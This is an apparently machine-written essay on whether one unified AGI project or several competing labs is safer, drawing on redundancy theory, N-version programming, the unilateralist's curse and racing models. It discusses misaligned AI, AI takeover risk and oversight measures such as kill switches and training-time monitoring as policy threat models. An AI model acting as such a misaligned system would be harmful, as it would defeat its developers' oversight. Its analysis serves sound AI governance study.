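# Research monoculture and single points of failure in a unified AGI project

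## One AGI project or several: the proposals and the dispute

In a unified AGI project, only one organisation may train the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. No such project exists. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train some of the most capable systems of their time and compete to do so first. These companies are called frontier developers or, more loosely, labs. Some researchers would like one government, or several together, to replace them with a single project, hoping that a developer without rivals could slow down when the work became dangerous. Critics answer that such a project would also try fewer ideas, become bureaucratic and leave nobody outside it with the skill to catch its mistakes.

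Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, though authors differ on how capable a system must be to qualify. Much of the argument concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers can repair this fault in a weak system, but the fear is that they could not repair it in a system more capable than they are.

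The number of organisations working on a problem does not determine how many approaches they try. Ten labs can all rely on the same method, and one large organisation can fund rival teams to pursue different ones. A field is a research monoculture when nearly all effort goes into one family of approaches, however many organisations share the work.

### What counts as one project

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) with Rose Hadshar, counts AGI development as centralised when only one project does pre-training. This is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities from an enormous body of data. By this definition, a government that inspects every lab and licenses every large training run has not created a unified project, as long as more than one developer can get a licence. A unified project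 can also leave other companies plenty to do. Hadshar and Davidson sketch one that is allowed to do only pre-training and safety testing, and must share models close to its best with private firms, which adapt them and compete to sell them.

Proposals differ over who would run the project. It could be a single country, usually the United States. This version is usually called a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, though Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. Alternatively, a coalition of allies could pool its money and computer chips, or a global body, perhaps under the United Nations, could hold a monopoly on behalf of everyone.

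Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the governing board of the first AGI project would have to decide what the system should aim at, and would by default control the later systems it built. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds), the project might gain enough of an advantage to dominate every other power and become a world government in practice. The note concludes, with weak confidence, that a project run by a coalition of democracies would be safer than one run by a single government and more feasible than one open to all. If the board did have this much control, its choice of aims would also be a single point of failure (a component whose failure alone brings down the whole system), because those aims would carry over into every later system.

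### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill has worked out the coalition version in enough detail to evaluate. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out his plan for an "Intelsat for AGI". Intelsat was an international organisation that governments founded to own a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that it is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN because AGI will probably serve commercial ends more than military or scientific ones. MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise.

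The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to the semiconductor supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. A draft treaty, which also appears in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, limits training outside the project. Members may not train a model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) unless the project approves. They must also accept oversight to verify that the model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research in any meaningful way. The project can change the threshold as methods improve.

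That permission clause makes it slightly unclear whether the plan is for a single project. In MacAskill's summary, members would ban all frontier training outside the project, which would clearly make it a unified one. But if the project approved large training runs by outsiders often enough, it would start to look like a licensing body for several developers.

Only countries would vote, according to their investment. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning roughly those that keep to the training limit and do not attack members, and other investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. A simple majority would settle ordinary questions, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, when to deploy it and which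 lab to hire, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

The second condition matters more than it seems to. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 shares, or about 67.5 per cent, and could pass a two-thirds vote alone. The draft treaty text omits this condition.

The project would contract the work of building AGI to one or more companies (MacAskill names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples) and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Three contractors with freedom over their methods could preserve much of whatever variety exists today, while a single contractor would bring little beyond its own habits. The draft permits either arrangement and contains no rule for maintaining rival safety approaches. It does include careful safeguards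 against a takeover by one member. Half the computing power would sit outside the United States, every founding government would have access to kill switches, and the founders would each hold an encrypted part of the model. These safeguards would not help if all the founders had trusted the same faulty training method.

### The case for and against centralising

Hadshar and Davidson examined whether there should be one AGI project or several because they thought nobody had analysed the question in enough detail. They consider only Western developers and begin with racing. A company that fears a rival will overtake it has a reason to skimp on safety, and a single Western project would have no Western rival.

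Hadshar and Davidson accept that a single project would reduce racing, but expect the gain to be smaller than it first appears. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation can temper a race between companies. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals scrutinise one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

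It is less clear how centralising would affect the race with China. Pooling all Western computing power ought to speed up American work, and a longer lead would give the project more time to pause when the work became dangerous. But China might respond by centralising its own work, trying harder to steal the models, or blockading Taiwan, where much of the world's advanced chip production takes place. A project that politicians had sold as the way to beat China might also be politically hard to stop, however long its lead.

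Hadshar and Davidson give one line each to bureaucracy and reduced innovation, as things that could slow the American side down. They do not consider whether a single project would try fewer ways of making AI safe. That is a gap, because reduced innovation may not only shorten a country's lead by some months but also mean that nobody tries the safety method that would have worked, which is a different kind of harm.

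For Hadshar and Davidson, the deciding issue is power. They argue that a single project would command more resources than any competitor does now, work more closely with the US government, and have less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. Fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. They worry in particular about secret loyalties, where someone trains an AI system to covertly serve a small group, perhaps in a coup. A well-designed project could have checks and balances, but these would be a matter of policy, and a project with enormous power could abandon them. Companies that must compete to survive cannot remove the constraint of competition so easily.

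They are undecided about security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a more tempting target. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined.

They are most confident that nobody should be sure centralising would be good. Their best guess is that it would be somewhat bad on balance, because it would concentrate power. They name several things that could change this guess, and the most important here is the size of the misalignment risk. They put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, which they note is lower than many others' estimates, and they have not modelled the trade-off between that risk and the concentration of power. Someone who thinks the misalignment risk is much higher, and that a single project would reduce it, could accept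 all their reasoning about power and still want to centralise. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is larger than the difference between the two arrangements.

MacAskill leans the other way. He expects an international project to produce less racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment than regulated private companies would, but he lists concentration of power and reduced innovation as disadvantages. He also expects it to constrain any one country better than a purely American project would, but to be more bureaucratic. He worries that bureaucracy could let competitors get ahead, and that it could produce incompetence that leads to an AI takeover.

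MacAskill's support was tentative from the start, and in a footnote he says he has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal. He now gives more weight to the possibilities that AI systems improving their own software will accelerate progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend). Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly, because less explosive progress reduces the need for one body able to halt it, and competition helps to supply alignment if customers will pay for it.

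Slowing AI development does not require merging projects, either. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes that humanity delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and allow dozens of companies to catch up with the leaders. This plan combines caution with more developers than exist today, though states might not be able to enforce it.

### Where things stood in autumn 2026

US policy moved towards supervising several labs while leaving them separate. In July more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI programs that act on their own, had hacked outside companies. More than 1,300 lab employees then signed a letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier" (Townhall, *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*, 2026), and the labs petitioned for an antitrust exemption.

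On 29 September President Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee these measures. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets up no common government auditor or single testing method, though the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. The accord does not change the number of developers, but it may reduce the number of safety approaches, since companies that write their standards together may come to work in the same way.

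On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It coordinates federal policy and has 120 days to report on the risks, the opportunities and the government's proper role. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not function as a research laboratory. Its purpose is openly competitive, and Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." In November the Justice Department added its own task force to coordinate law enforcement. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the attorney general's assurance that "American innovators" would continue to power development.

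Calls for public ownership also grew. Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, said in September that AI firms facing unlimited liability might have to ask the government to nationalise them. Mint's *Palantir’s Karp joins Altman, Amodei, Musk in calling for AI guardrails* described this as a call for nationalisation, but NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please* reports that when an interviewer pressed him on whether the state should take over, he said he was unsure. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, supported nationalisation outright, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. In Italy the Five Star Movement asked for "state-run" AI, while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI want more state involvement without using the word nationalisation, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026). Earlier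 in the year, Adam Thierer had argued against government control or ownership in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Nationalising AI labs would not necessarily create a unified project. A state that bought half of every lab would own several frontier developers, and would have a unified project only if it then merged them or shut all but one. Other politicians wanted no project at all. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress in late November to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

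### Four claims to test

Critics of a unified project make three claims that can be tested against evidence. First, it would narrow the range of safety approaches, assuming one management would fund fewer rival ideas than several would. Second, bureaucracy would slow the work, which is a drawback only if slower progress is worse. Third, one mistake could decide the outcome because no second developer would be working from different assumptions. This last claim depends on whether today's labs actually have different assumptions. Supporters of a single project reply that having several developers is more dangerous, since each one that trains a powerful enough system adds another chance of disaster.

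## Redundancy, correlated failure and single points of failure

In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 16 per cent of the maize crop in the United States, a loss worth about $8 billion today, according to *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024). *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) puts the loss at 15 per cent. Farmers had planted many different hybrids, but an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of the maize shared a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. Plants with this trait do not produce fertile pollen, which saved seed companies the cost of removing tassels by hand. They were also unusually vulnerable to a new strain of southern corn leaf blight, until then a minor disease. Don Duvick, chief corn breeder at the seed company Pioneer, says in MPR's *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984) that breeders had not known about this weakness.

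Buying from a different company gave a farmer little protection, since that company's seed probably had the same trait. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* recounts that Art Hooker, a researcher at the University of Illinois, had warned in the spring of 1970 that the hybrids came from many different inbred lines but shared this one trait.

The loss was still far smaller than the share of the crop at risk. *Mapping the 1970 corn blight* (agro.biodiver.se, 2012) shows that county yields were very poor in the southeast but normal or good in the north and west, since a shared weakness does damage only where something triggers it. The epidemic also lasted just one year, and breeders could return to ordinary maize because 10 to 15 per cent of the crop had never had the trait. AI developers could not count on a similar chance to recover if a very powerful system turned out to be misaligned.

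### Backups and shared causes

A system has redundancy when it contains backups that can take over if a component fails. A backup removes a single point of failure only if it keeps working when the component it replaces fails. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, uses the term "common-cause failure" for cases where several components fail from a shared root cause. A monoculture makes common-cause failures more likely.

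A unified project that relied on one training method would be a single point of failure, whereas ten labs relying on that method would be a monoculture. One lab could collapse without stopping the others, but a flaw in the method could make all ten fail.

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes several cases in which backups failed together. In 1982 a Boeing 747 lost all four engines when it flew through volcanic ash, though it could have flown on one. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down because its software produced a number too large for it to handle. Control passed to an identical backup computer, which shut down for the same reason.

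Suppose a system has three backups, any one of which would be enough, and each fails 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, meaning that one failure does not change the chance of another, the probability that all three fail together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Engineers often correct this figure with the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains how to split the failure rate into a shared part and an independent part. If p is the chance that one component fails, the chance that all three fail is roughly

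βp + ((1 − β)p)³

With p at 1 per cent and β at a tenth, this comes to 0.001 + 0.0000007, or about one in a thousand. Making a tenth of the failures shared makes total failure a thousand times more likely than if all failures were independent. Halving β would halve the risk, but further backups would barely help, because they reduce only the second term, which is already tiny.

The model is crude because it assumes that every component fails whenever the common cause occurs, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* notes, whereas the blight spared much of the country. The result also depends on the estimate of β, which engineers in industry usually get by having experts score a checklist about the system's design and operation.

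### Independent programmers, shared mistakes

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program independently, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Proponents expected the versions to fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported a large test of that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

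Knight and Leveson had students at two universities, in Virginia and California, write 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Once a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

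The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But on 1,255 of the million tests, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Each of the common faults that Knight and Leveson first examined appeared in programs from both universities, so the students had not simply picked them up from the same teachers. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees. As one explanation, Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so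 different people go wrong in the same places. If that is right, rival AI labs could make the same mistake without copying each other.

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who championed the method, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually and tested too little, on too small a problem, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' own studies where failure rates were available, and that the critics had never tested for independence statistically. They added that a NASA-led group that included one of the critics had already collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities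 and also found that failures were not independent. In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still described the question as debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

The extra versions in the original study were still well worth having. Combining three versions cut the average failure rate from 7 in 10,000 to 4 in 100,000, about 17 times lower. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been roughly one in a million, so anyone who had multiplied their failure probabilities would have badly overestimated how safe the combination was.

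Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. Anyone trying to prove that several AI projects would not all fail together would face the same difficulty. Meanwhile, AI has made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many at once. The benefit will depend partly on how similar the models' mistakes are, which researchers have started to measure.

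### How a better tool can leave everyone worse off

A shared method can do harm even without a sudden shock such as a new disease. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each want to hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. A firm can use its own staff's ranking or an algorithm's. The algorithm is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they get the same list.

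Suppose candidate A is the best, B is second and C is the worst, but the algorithm ranks them A, C, B. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire A and C. If one firm uses its own staff instead, and they happen to rank B first, the two firms hire A and B. The algorithm's mistake about B and C then has no effect, because the one firm using it hires A.

Separate rankings are not always better, because staff make more mistakes than the algorithm, but Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that they can be under two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on each list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate, because the first firm then leaves better candidates behind. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the staff are, there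 is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would prefer to use regardless of what the other does, even though both firms would hire better people if neither used it.

The trap arises from competition. A firm that switches to the algorithm makes a better choice when it goes first but leaves worse candidates for its rival. The rival then does best to switch too. Both can end up worse off than before, though neither would gain by switching back alone.

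In the paper's numerical examples, the harm is small. With three firms and four candidates whose quality ranges from 0 to 1, each firm gets about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Another example gives a loss of about 4 per cent. If the algorithm is far more accurate than the staff, the firms do better using it, and under some assumptions about how ranking errors arise, sharing it does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

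The hiring model gives a reason to doubt that competition will maintain variety. The firms converge on one method without being merged or told what to use, because each does better by adopting it. Several AI labs could abandon a less promising safety approach in the same way, even if the world would be safer with someone working on it. Hiring is an imperfect comparison with research, since two firms cannot hire the same person but two labs can pursue the same idea.

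### When backups add danger

Adding backups can also make a system more dangerous. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the 11 September 2001 attacks led experts to call for more guards at American nuclear sites.

His first concern is that a new component can add a new way to destroy the whole system. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes an example in which an aircraft can stay in the air on one engine, but 40 per cent of engine failures, such as those that start a fire, destroy the other engines too. Suppose, for simplicity, that each engine fails once in a thousand flights. An aircraft with one engine would crash once in a thousand flights. One with two engines would crash about 0.8 times in a thousand, because each engine adds a 0.4-in-1,000 chance of destroying everything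 and the two would almost never fail independently on the same flight. With three engines the rate would be about 1.2 in a thousand, worse than with one. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

Backups also make a system more complex. Something has to detect a failure and switch to the backup, and as Downer points out, engineers cannot keep adding backups for the switching equipment, because those backups would need switching equipment of their own. Eventually the system depends on a component that has no backup. A unified project with several rival safety teams would have a similar weakness in whoever decided which team to believe.

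Unlike engines, people also know that they have backups and may take less care as a result, which Sagan calls social shirking. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that it contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people took part in reviews of the craft, but none noticed that some switches were upside down.

Sagan also worries about overconfidence, because people who feel protected may take greater risks. After laws required childproof caps on aspirin bottles, more children were poisoned because parents left the bottles out of the medicine cabinet. He similarly attributes the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger to managers trusting a backup seal that the cold had weakened along with the main one.

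The strength of these effects is much less certain. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards provide no protection at all. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004) changes only the form of the penalty, so that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level, and protection no longer collapses. If the reduction is 5 per cent, protection rises to almost 100 per cent and stays there as the force grows. Bunn adds that guards may fight harder if they think they can win, and that a larger force can require two people to be present for critical tasks. He regards Sagan's argument as a warning to think carefully, and notes that there are no public data on how strong the effects are.

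*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) describes a simulation built from Sagan's ideas. In the simulation, adding guards could be counterproductive because of common-mode errors, in which one fault disables all the guards. Shirking made that problem worse, but overconfidence did not make the system backfire. Because the simulation starts from Sagan's hypotheses, it tests their consistency more than their truth.

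### Two questions for any AI arrangement

Whether several developers are safer than one depends on how correlated their failures are, and on whether harm occurs when one fails or only when all do. The table shows three developers that each have an illustrative 1 per cent chance of failing. The middle row uses the beta-factor model.

| Failures with a shared cause | All three fail | At least one fails |
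|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| One in ten | 0.1% | 2.77% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

Correlation between developers' failures makes it more likely that all of them will fail, but less likely that at least one will. Differences between developers are therefore valuable if the danger is that nobody finds a safety method that works, because harm then requires every developer to fail. But if the danger is that someone releases a system capable of causing a catastrophe, one failure is enough, so each developer that can fail in its own way adds to the risk.

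A single developer with the same 1 per cent chance of failing would match the bottom row in both columns. Merging three labs with different methods would therefore make it much more likely that every approach fails, and less likely that at least one lab causes a disaster. If the labs already shared every weakness, merging them would change neither probability.

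## More developers, more chances of a disaster

Three arguments support the claim that every additional developer adds to the chance of a disaster. First, developers may judge the danger differently, and the most optimistic one may go ahead while the cautious ones hold back. Second, even if everyone agrees about the danger, each project carries its own risk of disaster. Third, thieves can target whichever project has the worst security. Racing between developers then makes each project riskier. These problems have different remedies, some of which do not involve merging projects.

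### When the most optimistic judgement wins

In 1859 Thomas Austin brought one or two dozen rabbits to Australia for hunting. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this story to illustrate what they call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, someone will take it more often than is good, because the person who acts is the one most optimistic about the result.

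In their model, N actors consider a step whose true value to everyone is V. Each actor's estimate is V plus a random error, independent of the others' errors, and each goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. An actor then holds back from a harmful step with probability F(−V), and the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

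Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so a typical error is as large as the harm. A lone actor wrongly goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is 29 per cent with two actors, 50 per cent with four and 82 per cent with ten. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards acting. The average estimate becomes more reliable as the group grows, but whether anyone goes ahead depends on the highest estimate.

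Each additional developer adds more risk if its errors are independent of the others'. AI labs whose staff read the same papers and run the same tests will tend to misjudge a system together. If their errors were identical, ten labs would be no more likely than one to go ahead wrongly. One of the few advantages of a research monoculture is therefore that it weakens the unilateralist's curse.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one actor can block a step. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a resolution. A pause in AI development that needed every frontier developer's consent would have the same weakness, as would an international project that gave each founder a veto.

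"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes three remedies. The actors can pool their information and reasoning, though they may still disagree, and sometimes the information is itself dangerous. They can also correct for their situation by asking what the step would be worth if everyone else had decided against it. In an example where the values of possible steps are normally distributed around zero, each actor should go ahead only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two actors, or 1 when there are four. Or they can defer to a group decision whatever they privately believe, by following existing law, holding a vote or imagining how a vote would go. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the next year agreed on guidelines.

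One rule that Bostrom and colleagues consider is to let the tallest person decide. This removes the group's bias towards acting but leaves everyone exposed to that person's mistakes. A unified project similarly replaces many decision-makers with one. In the example above, a single decision-maker wrongly goes ahead 16 per cent of the time, while at least one of five actors free to act alone does so 58 per cent of the time. If the five hold a majority vote, at least three have to misjudge the step, which happens about 3 per cent of the time. So several developers bound by a vote would do better than one, provided they judged independently and accepted the result. A unified project could hold the same vote among its own teams, if they also judged independently.

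However, it is hard to decide who should vote. People who think a step is unwise may never acquire the ability to take it, so a vote among those who can act is biased towards acting. For example, a vote among AI labs would leave out everyone who had declined to build AGI.

Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history does not clearly support holding back. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of the people with access to them presumably thought he should not. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises this admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who did harm, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting merely offset this. They do not count good and bad cases, so it remains unclear whether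 history favours holding back. The historical record is in any case a poor guide to actions that could end humanity, because it contains only actions that humanity survived.

### Each project as a separate gamble

Having more developers could multiply the danger even if they all agreed about it. The researcher Aaron Scher made this argument in the online discussion of Forethought's essay on a single Western project. He compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of aligned and misaligned systems. Nobody knows the proportions, though better alignment research improves them. More projects mean more draws, partly because nobody can call a halt.

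Scher's argument also depends on the premise that a misaligned system does more harm than an aligned one does good. If so, an aligned system that arrives three months before a misaligned one does not help much. He would like a tightly controlled process in which researchers make one draw, inspect the result carefully and use any aligned system to improve the odds before drawing again.

He distinguishes the urn argument from the unilateralist's curse, which arises because actors hold different beliefs. In the urn argument, each project takes an independent risk, and the aim is to take that risk as few times as possible. He also distinguishes it from racing, which makes each draw riskier and leads developers to draw more often.

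Suppose each project has a 5 per cent chance of producing a disaster. The chance that at least one of four independent projects does so is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5 per cent

If the four labs shared every flaw, they would succeed or fail together, and their combined risk would stay at 5 per cent. If half of each lab's risk came from shared flaws, the combined risk would be about 12 per cent under the beta-factor model. A single project is safer if its risk is lower than the combined risk of the labs it replaces. If the labs' risks are independent, the project could be three times as dangerous as each lab and still be safer than the four together. If the labs share all their flaws, merging them increases the risk whenever the merged project is more careless than a typical lab.

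The overall risk depends on the number of systems trained, which can differ from the number of projects. A single project that trained four systems in turn, each with its own 5 per cent risk, would also run an 18.5 per cent risk overall. It could lower that risk only by training fewer systems or by learning something between one system and the next. If it hired three rival contractors, as MacAskill's plan allows, it might train as many systems as three companies would.

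A regulator could limit the number of risky training runs without merging the companies. Scher expects such regulation to go poorly, and thinks that if it worked it would amount to centralisation, because a central body would decide who could train what and how. Davidson replied that licensing is not centralisation by his definition, because no single project ends up in sole control. Both could be right, since a regulator might provide most of the safety Scher wants while leaving several organisations able to do the work, as Davidson wants.

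### Thieves can choose the weakest project

A stolen model is dangerous whoever built it. Scher expects a government project to take security at least as seriously as the average AI company does. But companies vary, and a thief needs only the least careful of them. He illustrates the point with invented numbers. Suppose attackers have a 50 per cent chance of stealing from a single project. If there are three projects, attackers have to divide their effort and may want each model less, so suppose the chance falls to 33 per cent for each. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is then

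1 − 0.67³ = 70 per cent

Three projects would be as secure as the single one only if the chance of theft from each fell to about 21 per cent. This calculation assumes that the three attacks succeed or fail independently. If all three projects relied on the same vulnerable software, one flaw could expose them all, and the chance of a theft could be as low as 33 per cent, although the thief would then get three models. Scher also assumes that the projects are similarly capable, which he calls a bad assumption. A model stolen from a less capable project would be less dangerous.

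Hadshar, Davidson's co-author on the essay, agreed in the Forethought discussion that a single project would probably be more secure, but argued that it matters more whether several projects could all be secure enough. She expected that the US government could give two to five projects very strong protection, perhaps up to the highest level on a common five-level scale.

Another participant argued that a single project with the same total resources would probably give attackers fewer ways in, since it would need to check one set of software libraries instead of three. Hadshar replied that the government might spend far more to beat China. Three labs with 100 staff each could become a national project with 1,000, any of whom could leak or spy.

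Centralising may protect models better from some thieves than from others. Forethought's essay suggests that it would keep models from weaker actors, who could not overcome the better defences. China is more skilled, and a national American project would give it more reason to try to steal them. The security case for merging is therefore stronger if the main fear is terrorists obtaining a model than if it is a rival state doing so.

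### How racing changes the odds

The urn argument takes the danger of each draw as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could increase that danger. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

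A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its safety level alone. Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

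s = μ/(en)

If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose total safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams (n) and their enmity (e), and falls as skill becomes more important (μ).

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

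| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five raises the chance of a disaster in every row of the table. Less obviously, so does knowing how far along the other teams are. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, whereas a team that doesn't know its rivals' progress has to choose a level of safety that makes sense on average. AI companies that publish their test scores keep one another fairly well informed about who is ahead.

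Adding teams can make the race safer, however, if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is usually the most helpful way to reduce their number, but halving enmity also helps a lot. In the table, five teams with low enmity and no knowledge of each other's abilities are safer than two hostile teams with some knowledge. Trust, shared discoveries and agreed aims could reduce enmity without a merger.

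The model also implies that a monopoly would be perfectly safe. A team with no rivals to beat would choose total safety, which in the model means no disasters. But the model's teams all know how to build a safe AI already and decide only how much safety to give up. If nobody knows how, removing competition takes away a reason to skimp on safety, but the remaining team still doesn't know how to build an AI safely. The model leaves out the possibility that a second team would find the method the first one missed.

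### One good project may be enough

Davidson's reply to the urn argument concerns that second team. He wrote that Scher assumes one bad apple spoils the bunch, but that it is also plausible that "one good apple saves the bunch". A single responsible lab could find a way to align powerful systems and share it. It could show experimentally that standard training methods produce AI that seeks power, which would alarm the other labs and their regulators. Or it could prove that careful development is commercially viable, which would deprive its rivals of an excuse for carelessness.

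The economist Jack Hirshleifer had described this disagreement in general terms decades earlier. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) studied public goods, which benefit a whole community no matter who pays for them. Economists usually calculated the total supply of a public good by adding up what each member contributed. But in a weakest-link problem, the worst performer determines the outcome for everyone, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. In a best-shot problem, the best performer determines the outcome, as when the community needs one great prize and anyone might win it.

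Suppose five independent projects each have a 40 per cent chance of solving alignment. If one solution is enough, the chance of getting it is

1 − 0.6⁵ = 92 per cent

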